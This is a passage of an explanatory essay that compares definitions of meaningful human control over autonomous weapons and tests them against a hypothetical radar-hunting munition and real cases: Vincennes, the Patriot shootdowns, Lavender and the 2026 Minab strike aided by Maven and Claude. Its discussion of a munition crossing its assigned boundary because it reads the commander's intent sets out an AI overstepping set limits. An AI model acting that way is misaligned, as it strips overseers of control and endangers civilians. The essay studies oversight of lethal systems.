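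A great advantage of this definition is that armies could adopt it immediately, but because it starts from accepted practice, it can't be used to criticize much of what they do today. Leveringhaus, for example, thinks that bombing from 15,000 feet already sacrifices something of moral value, and the definition rules out that kind of criticism. What counts as "sufficient" information also depends on the law, and lawyers disagree about how much a commander must assess in advance.

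Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that they haven't settled the level at which people must exercise control. A general who writes the rules of engagement, an officer who orders an attack and an engineer who designs the weapon all have some control over the use of force. They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law or an additional requirement, which even a lawful weapon could fail to meet.

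### Individual attacks and the legal floor

In 2016 Heather Roff, a scholar of war and technology, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 defined the phrase in more detail, arguing that people need to establish control before, during and after a war. Before a war, engineers must make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and armies must train those who will use it. During the war, the user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the surroundings. People must also exercise timely judgment and action, and be able to intervene in time. Afterwards, institutions must be able to hold people accountable.

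Roff and Moyes were particularly worried that the idea of an attack would expand. If a commander can make one legal assessment for two hours and one box, another might make one for a month and a province, and call everything that followed a single attack. Humans would still make every assessment, but they would make far fewer of them for the same number of strikes. Roff and Moyes therefore wanted human control over individual attacks, at the tactical level.

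The radar strike could satisfy them before and after the war, but during the two hours nobody could intervene, and the information about civilians dated from that morning. They would probably reject the patrol as described, but "timely" is almost as open to interpretation as "appropriate". A government could argue that a judgment made ninety minutes earlier is timely where nothing is likely to change.

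In the same year, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thought some imprecision was useful because it let states with different aims support the same principle and left room for new technology. Instead of a full definition, she proposed a minimum in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, where she argued that any interpretation must respect the protections humanitarian law already provides, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. States could add requirements, but they could not interpret the phrase in a way that reduced civilians' existing protection.

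Crootof's floor permits the radar strike if the commander could comply with those rules at launch, which is plausible over desert. It would also count against an overly rigid demand for human involvement, such as a law requiring a person to approve every interception of an incoming rocket. If crews were usually too slow, that law would get more civilians killed even though it increased human control.

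The floor is probably the least controversial definition, because states already accept the law it rests on. For the same reason, it does little to address the concerns of Asaro and Heyns, who think that a person owes the target something even when the attack is lawful. People who accept this definition can also still disagree about what the law requires.

### Control without an operator

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, took an approach in 2018 that doesn't rely on anyone holding a switch. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is in some sense their own. Applied to machines, this gives two conditions:

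- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who designed or used it, who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

The patrol commander understood the munition and accepted the risk, and so could meet the tracing condition. The tracking condition is harder to meet. The commander wants to destroy enemy radars, but presumably not if a family has stopped beside one or its crew is trying to surrender. The munition detects only radar signals, so it could not detect the family or a white flag.

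Its defenders could answer that "the system" includes the people who plan the mission. By drawing the box over empty desert, the commander made the system respond to the presence of civilians, even though the munition can't detect them. That answer is fair for families who live in the area, but weaker for a family driving through. It doesn't help with surrender, because drawing a box can't stop the two soldiers from deciding to give up. The strike meets the tracking condition only if surrender was too unlikely to matter.

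On this account, a more sophisticated munition that recognized the family and held its fire would be under more meaningful human control, even if it were more autonomous and nobody could communicate with it. People similarly say that a manager has more control over a department whose staff understand what the work is for than over one whose staff must ask about everything.

The account is attractive because it connects control to what people care about, but it is hard to use in an inspection. Testers would have to show that the weapon responded to moral reasons across situations they could not list in advance, which is close to the problem McDowell raised about moral rules. The designer, the commander and the government may also have different reasons. If the commander would accept one civilian death to destroy a radar, but the designer built the munition to allow none, someone has to decide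 whose reasons the weapon should track.

### Many people, each with part of the decision

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thought the debate had focused too much on the last person to handle the weapon. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she described how air forces plan a strike. Commanders set objectives, and staff find and vet targets to meet them. Analysts match weapons to targets and estimate the damage. A commander approves the plan, crews prepare and carry it out, and others assess the results. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the building. If meaningful control had to lie with the pilot, much ordinary bombing would lack it. Ekelhof concluded that control is spread across the process.

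This describes how armies work better than the picture of one operator and one button. But it leaves open how much control the process as a whole must contain, so it doesn't settle the case of the radar strike. The comparison with planned bombing is also imperfect, because somebody, even if not the pilot, has vetted the building to be bombed, while nobody has vetted the particular radar that is hit.

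Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* turns the same idea into a proposal. It describes human control as a series of judgments by different people during the life of a weapon. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator's screen will show. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and limit where, for how long and against what it may be used. Operators guide it, observe it and stop it if necessary. It argues that operators in some ways have the least control, because they get tired, trust the machine too readily or can't keep up with it. It recommends that lawyers be involved from the design stage and that states specify who exercises judgment, when and where.

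That recommendation is more useful than the label "embedded human judgment." The label would most likely cover the radar strike, because an engineer judged which signals to include in the target profile and the commander judged the area and the time. But neither had to decide whether this particular radar was a lawful target, and adding people to the chain doesn't change that unless one of them is responsible for deciding.

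If a government described each person's task in writing, as Just Security recommends, it would at least have to admit when it had assigned a task to nobody. It could then argue openly that nobody needs to do that task in an empty desert.

### Three roles and a sliding scale

In a 2021 paper, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the view that the human should be a fail-safe, someone who can answer for the attack, and a moral agent who takes the decision. Different missions need different levels of control to fill these roles, so the paper proposes rules that assign a level from its version of Sharkey's five-level scale according to what the weapon is for, where it will operate, and how its software works.

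For example, a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea might need only a supervisor who can stop it (level 4). A weapon that attacks people in a city, or whose software learns from experience, would need much more. Without an agreed exception, a human must choose the targets.

The two-hour patrol is at level 5, so the default rules it out. Only one of the three roles is clearly filled, because the commander can answer for the strike. Nobody can act as a fail-safe once the munition is in the air, and whether a moral agent made the decision depends on whether choosing a type of target counts as deciding to attack a particular target of that type.

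The scheme is probably the easiest of these to turn into a treaty, since it sets out an answer for each kind of weapon and makes clear that the answers differ. The difficulty is that states will want exceptions. A state that makes radar-hunting munitions will want them exempted, and will point out that radars are military objects, usually some way from civilians. Governments would then have to negotiate over specific weapons, which is harder than agreeing on a phrase, but a commander would learn much more from the result.

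### From control to command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund to identify four elements shared by the many definitions of meaningful human control. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers must test the weapon until its behavior is predictable. A system of accountability must cover the weapon's whole life, from design to disposal.

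Hepworth and colleagues think the demand for intervention defeats the purpose of autonomy. Like Sparrow, they point to jamming and the need for speed. They prefer to model the relationship between humans and machines on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to work out how. Under "meaningful human command", a machine acts on its own within the commander's intent. The phrase comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who compared a commander's advance instructions to those that patients leave about their medical care.

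The radar strike passes easily. The commander said what to destroy, where and for how long, and the munition did it. But Hepworth and colleagues' own example, a rescue, raises a problem for strikes. A commander sends a robotic vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery, and tells it to report with a recommendation if any change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier. Partway through, the commander hears about the detour and approves it.

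Most people would want the vehicle to do this. Suppose the munition is out of contact and detects a radar a kilometer outside its box. The commander's main aim is to destroy the enemy's air defenses, so the same reasoning might lead the munition to cross the boundary. But the boundary was there because no one had checked for civilians beyond it. A commander can approve a detour while the vehicle is still driving, but approving the strike after the explosion would be of very little use.

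Mission command also relies on things machines lack. Commanders give a lieutenant freedom partly because the two have trained together, trust each other and can both face a court-martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, but say a commander can have confidence in them instead. They place accountability with the military unit as a whole. That may satisfy an army, but Sparrow wanted a particular person to answer to the victims' relatives.

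### Eleven verdicts on one strike

The table below applies each definition to the patrol over empty desert, with a tested munition and no radio link. Several verdicts are inferences, because few of these writers discuss a case exactly like it.

| Definition | Verdict on the radar strike | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 and 2023 | Permitted, if senior officials approved the weapon | The commander set the type of target, the area and the time |
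| Article 36, 2013 | Probably not permitted | Nobody had information about this particular radar |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Not permitted | Nobody could see changes in the area or abort |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Permitted | The commander made an informed decision and knew enough to judge it lawful |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Probably not permitted | Nobody could intervene during the two hours |
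| Crootof, 2016 | Permitted, if lawful | The floor adds nothing to distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | Doubtful | The commander can answer for it, but the munition could not respond to a surrender |
| Ekelhof, 2019 | No fixed verdict | Many people shared control, and she sets no minimum |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021 | Not permitted by default | The munition chose the target and nobody could act as a fail-safe |
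| Just Security, embedded human judgment | Probably permitted | Engineers and the commander made the judgments beforehand |
| Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Permitted | The munition stayed within the commander's intent |

Small changes to the facts would alter many of these verdicts. If there were a town inside the box, Horowitz and Scharre would probably reject the strike, because the commander could no longer know enough to ensure that it was lawful. The strike would fall below Crootof's floor for much the same reason. If there were a radio link, a live picture and half a minute to look at it, Roff and Moyes might accept the strike. The link would also move the munition from level 5 to level 4 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, but they would still want states to agree on an exception before anyone used the munition.

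## What weapons in service show about human judgment, 1988 to 2026

Most of these definitions assume that a person with enough information, time and authority will use them to make a judgment. Crews have operated highly automated air defenses since the 1980s, and some of their mistakes give reason to doubt that assumption. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread accurate data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 American missile crews trusted software that was wrong and shot down two friendly aircraft.

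### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers that could track many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what happened next from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

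At 6:47 Greenwich time, Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people aboard, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Radar on the Vincennes detected the plane almost at once, flying toward the ship, but couldn't show its size. A sailor used a device that reads the identification codes aircraft transmit. The Airbus was sending a civilian code, but at about 6:50 the device briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The sailor had left the device set to the distance of the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew away, so the code may well have come from a military plane on the ground there.

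The sailor announced an F-14, and an operator put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The crew radioed repeated warnings, some of them on a civilian emergency channel that the pilots probably weren't monitoring. Rogers had planned to fire when the plane came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited when it reached that distance.

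In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, another sailor began calling out that the plane was descending, though his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen that it was climbing on the console in front of him, but passed the report on without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable. At 6:54 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor, and killed everyone aboard.

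Navy medical officers thought the sailor who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously changed the evidence to fit. Rogers first heard of the plane less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The large screens couldn't show altitude.

The investigators were American officers examining their own forces. They said Iran shared the blame, and they recommended no discipline. But they reported plainly that the tapes contradicted the crew on the most important point. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* recorded that senior officers had feared Aegis would turn out to be at fault.

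Supporters of autonomous weapons have good reason to cite this case, and Arkin listed scenario fulfillment among the human failings that robots would not have. Fogarty's team concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that this was "still a matter for human judgment". He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the plane was unidentified, was flying straight at them and didn't answer. Software with a rule to fire on any such aircraft would also have shot down the Airbus, even if it had read all the data correctly.

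The commander of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the same aircraft was no threat to his ship. He considered how close it would pass, the absence of any fighter radar signal, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and what earlier flights had done. He had an easier task than Rogers, since the plane wasn't flying at him and he wasn't in a gunfight, but he had little more information.

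### Patriot and the order to get ready

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, because the Tornado's transponder had almost certainly failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

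The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile by its flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. US Central Command found that this crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

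After this, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how their precaution failed. Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the research into what had gone wrong. Crews left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. But with the software in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

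So an officer gave the order that led to the launch, although nobody decided to fire. His order would have satisfied a rule that required a "positive human action" before each launch.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that military investigators had traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. Sparrow wanted the relatives of the dead to have someone to hold to account. In this case the operators could have been blamed, but the pilot's father, himself a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold them responsible.

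### How much to trust the machine

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. The other nine targeted Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of those missiles did any damage. People could not have aimed the interceptors by hand in the time available, so supporters of automation can fairly claim that it saved lives.

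Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same war, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so an operator who always agreed with the software would be wrong in about four cases out of 13. A crew that had seen it work well in thousands of routine checks would have little reason to expect its alarms to be wrong so often.

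In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that the army board concluded Patriot was "too lethal" to be operated by crews with so little training. He had warned of similar problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. In his experience, officials thought a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement for human control. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

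Critics of autonomous weapons cite Patriot as evidence that human control can be nominal, while supporters cite the Vincennes as evidence that people are worse than machines. Both are right about their own case. The Vincennes crew needed to trust the computer more about altitude, and the Patriot crews needed to trust it less about what kind of object they were seeing. A general instruction to trust or doubt the machine would have helped one and harmed the other. The crews needed to know which of their system's outputs were reliable, and in what conditions.

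Newer equipment has these problems too. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some systemic.

### Two catalogues of weapons

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international relations, looked for the same pattern across many more weapons. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they catalogued 28 air defense systems, examined their automated features, and studied well-known failures, including the Vincennes, the Patriot shootings and Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a summary by the study's co-publisher, cites an estimate that 89 states operate such air defense systems.

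Bode and Watts found that decades of added automation had gradually reduced the human role in specific decisions to fire. They think operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know what is happening around them, and have a real chance to question what the machine proposes. Operators often lacked some of these. Bode and Watts worry that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without ever deciding that it was acceptable, and will cite it as a precedent for newer weapons.

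The catalogue is good evidence of what the systems can do, but the recorded failures can't show how often human control fails, because there is no inquiry when a crew correctly leaves an airliner alone. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would also need records of the false alarms that operators caught, which armed forces seldom publish.

In 2023 Bode and Watts published a second study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, based on open-source information about 24 of these flying bombs. Their main finding was that outsiders could not tell how operators used them. Manufacturers usually say that a person approves each strike, but several of the munitions seemed technically able to attack without approval. Bode and Watts also worried that armies were using the munitions against people and in towns, where a target's status is harder to judge than when the target is a radar. They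 wanted states to require a person to verify each target. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* also describes loitering munitions as usually operated with human approval but apparently able to attack without it.

This would make any treaty hard to verify. An inspector can examine a munition, but whether a person approves its strikes may depend on a software setting that an operator can change in seconds. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged the British government to at least acknowledge that weapons with such functions are already in wide use.

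### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People act on a machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, or they miss something because the machine didn't alert them to it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that usually warned them of important events, and others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students who relied on it noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for those without it.

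In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. About 1,000 participants came from each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more competent or less competent. Participants could then change their answers, which let the researchers measure how much the advice influenced them.

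People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also made a difference. If knowing a little about AI makes people trust it too much, a short course could make a cautious operator overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and did not train anyone, so the pattern may partly reflect what kind of person learns about AI. The participants were also members of the public, who had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

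In another 2024 experiment, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to recall which label one of the images had carried and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

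It is sensible to listen to a second opinion when unsure of a memory, but the participants wrongly assumed that the robot's advice was informed. The researchers had scripted the advice in both 2024 experiments. A current AI model could describe what it sees and give reasons for its answers, which might help people catch its errors or might only make its wrong answers more convincing.

### Whether using the machines weakens judgment

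Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, thinks the problem goes deeper than inattention. She argues that working inside an AI targeting system limits a person's ability to act as a moral agent in three ways:

1. People tend to use quick, automatic reasoning with computers, which ignores doubt and missing evidence, and they come to see the machine as the expert.
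2. They can't tell what the machine based its recommendation on. An operator who knows a commander's prejudices can challenge an order that reflects them, but it is much harder to notice a prejudice hidden in training data.
3. The machine works too fast for careful thought, and its recommendations make action seem urgent.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility to define meaningful human control, and concluded that a well-designed system could keep people in control. Schwarz uses the same theory but doubts that people in such a system can meet its conditions, because they don't understand the process well enough for the decision to be their own. She also fears a long-run "de-skilling" of moral faculties, in which people who rarely make hard decisions about killing lose the ability to make them.

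People usually reply that training and better interfaces can fix this. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that Aegis show altitude on its large screens. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new displays and training to support it. The army began to teach operators how to question Patriot's classifications, and Hawley thinks the army's most important change was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong.

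One of Schwarz's own examples, a program that distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow in the background, supports this reply. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who built it in 2016, deliberately trained it to rely on the snow to see whether people would notice. At first, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the program. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture it had used, only three did. The students faced no enemy or deadline, but the experiment shows that a good display can reveal when a program is relying on the wrong evidence.

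Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome the first limitation, but she argues that frequent software updates could prevent operators from ever forming a reliable idea of how the system behaves. Hawley's account of Patriot partly supports her. Fourteen years after the shootings, training was still too short, and the army still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, operators still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened. Hawley nevertheless favors highly automated defenses against large missile attacks, provided that crews train on difficult cases and stay wary.

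Training and interface design can probably repair much of the damage where operators have time to think, but they can't give more time to a crew that has only a minute to decide. No one has shown that moral skill declines as Schwarz predicts. Hawley's evidence concerns vigilance and technical skill, and an operator who has stopped checking a radar track may still care a great deal about not killing the wrong person. Researchers could test Schwarz's claim by following crews for several years and comparing how they handle morally difficult cases before and after they start using the software.

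### Drones that lose their pilot

In Ukraine, jamming is the usual reason for removing the human from the last part of an attack. A pilot flies a small attack drone by video from its camera, but jammers near the target often cut the signal just before impact. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that takes over at the end. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows that image until it hits, even if the signal is lost.

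Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attack that had needed eight or nine drones now needed one or two. Nobody has tested these wartime estimates in controlled conditions, but they explain why armies want the technology. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

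Sparrow predicted in 2007 that jamming would push armies to stop relying on human approval. So far, these drones only partly confirm his prediction. A person still chooses the particular vehicle or soldier, so the drone resembles a guided missile more than the radar-hunting munition. If it loses its signal 500 meters from the target and flies at 100 kilometers an hour, the pilot's judgment is 18 seconds old when the drone hits, compared with at least ninety minutes on the commander's patrol. In that time a soldier could still raise his hands, as some in Ukraine have done in front of drones, but the pilot would not see him do it because the link is gone.

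The case changes if the drone loses sight of the target. Suppose the pilot marks a truck, the signal fails, and the truck disappears behind some trees. If the drone ends the attack and crashes in a field, it has stayed within the pilot's decision. A drone with the same hardware and only a few different lines of code could instead search for the truck and attack the next similar vehicle. It would then have selected a target itself, though the pilot might never know.

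In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets on its own using an onboard computer. The agency had examined the drone's components. Such an examination can show what a drone is equipped to do, but it is much harder to establish after an attack whether a person or the software chose a particular victim.

Lawyers have started to treat the loss of a weapon's data link as a separate problem. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), parliamentary researchers consider when a person's part in the decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control, and they list weapons with a broken data link, or without a continuous one, as a special case. They accept that people can make some legal assessments before an attack, but see legal and ethical concerns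 about decisions that have to be made on the spot. One such decision is whether a drone that has lost its signal should break off its attack. If its designers considered that question, they will have settled it in advance.

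## Human judgment beyond weapons, 2021 to 2026

A jammed attack drone finishes a strike after a person has chosen the target, but many headquarters now also use decision-support software before anyone makes a choice. Scholars have therefore begun to ask what human judgment requires beyond the weapon itself, including in cyber operations and in decisions to go to war or launch nuclear missiles.

### Why cheap predictions need more judgment

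Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argued that relying on AI makes people more important in war. Avi Goldfarb is an economist, and Jon Lindsay is an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer. They treat AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions, by which they mean using available data to fill in missing information. Software that labels a shape in a satellite photograph as a rocket launcher is predicting in this sense, even though the launcher is already there.

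On their account, a decision combines data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment means settling how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it. If the chance of rain is 30%, someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella should take one, because 30% of five is more than one, while someone who minds it only twice as much should not.

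Goldfarb and Lindsay think easier prediction increases demand for judgment because the two are used together, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Suppose analysts find 10 possible targets a day and officers spend half an hour on each, which takes five hours. If software finds 1,000 a day, the same care would take 500 hours.

Some tasks need much less judgment than others. In an earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorted military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

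| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines should work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Ordering spare parts is easy to automate because armies have years of records and everyone agrees on the goal of keeping trucks supplied with tires. A weapon sent to destroy enemy tanks also has a clear aim, but if its designers had few pictures of those tanks under snow, it might attack friendly ones. Analysts with millions of intercepted calls have plenty of data, but they must keep deciding which calls matter as the war changes. A government considering a ceasefire has little data about how the enemy would respond, and its ministers may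 disagree about what they want.

How hard the judgment is also affects who makes it. If a commander can state in advance what to do in each situation, authority moves to the top, because one decision can govern thousands of cases. Otherwise, junior staff have to judge each prediction as it arrives. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to respond by attacking human judgment with false data, disinformation and moral controversy.

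This is a practical claim about what makes armies effective. An army that wanted to massacre civilians would also need people to define its aims and notice when its data were out of date. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a more moral claim, that a system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss reasons not to attack them. It mentions the naked soldier, a case similar to Orwell's man holding up his trousers. On Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, sparing him is good judgment only if someone in the army cares about mercy.

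Their argument also explains why armies will need more judgment, but it doesn't show that armies will supply it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will free people to spend more time on higher-level choices, such as complying with humanitarian law, but qualifies it with "in a perfect world". The headquarters with 1,000 possible targets could hire 100 times as many officers, or it could keep the same officers and give them 18 seconds for each target.

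### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on how Israel had chosen targets in Gaza, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and said he had added nothing except a "stamp of approval". According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct.

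At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people did not belong to an armed group. Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these mistakes, because a man the software had wrongly marked would pass.

Israel acknowledges using software to help produce targets. In 2023 its army publicly described Gospel, which, as Wood and colleagues explain, deals with buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. But Israel denies the most serious claims about Lavender. The army said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

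Outsiders can't settle this, because the figure of 20 seconds comes from an anonymous source and the army has not published records of how long reviews took. It's also possible that the rules required an independent examination and some officers under pressure didn't carry it out.

People made important judgments in either case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Someone had to choose the score above which a person could be attacked. Commanders also decided who counted as a militant, and Abraham's sources said that when they broadened the definition, the system began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. The cutoff, like a preset limit on civilian deaths, was a judgment about cases in general, and a 20-second review could hardly count as a second judgment about the particular man.

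Wood and colleagues worry more about software that nominates targets than about software that only processes intelligence. Software that nominates targets lets people hand over the decision about who might live or die, and the way a screen presents a recommendation can make them more likely to accept it.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They had help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes. Senior American officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary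 in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports 13,500 American strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

Maven included Anthropic's Claude. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay explains that Claude helped planners sort information, choose targets and set priorities. He calls both programs decision support. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons, but this apparently didn't cover decision support.

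On the first day, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March at least 175 deaths. Officials told American reporters that the United States was responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. A United Nations mission saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

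Press accounts disagree about how much to blame the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and outdated data. Newer satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance that marked the school off from a military base, but reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The Decoder, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says the military missed a note identifying it as a school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The targeting software displayed such alerts, and the sources said officials bypassed them for "expediency".

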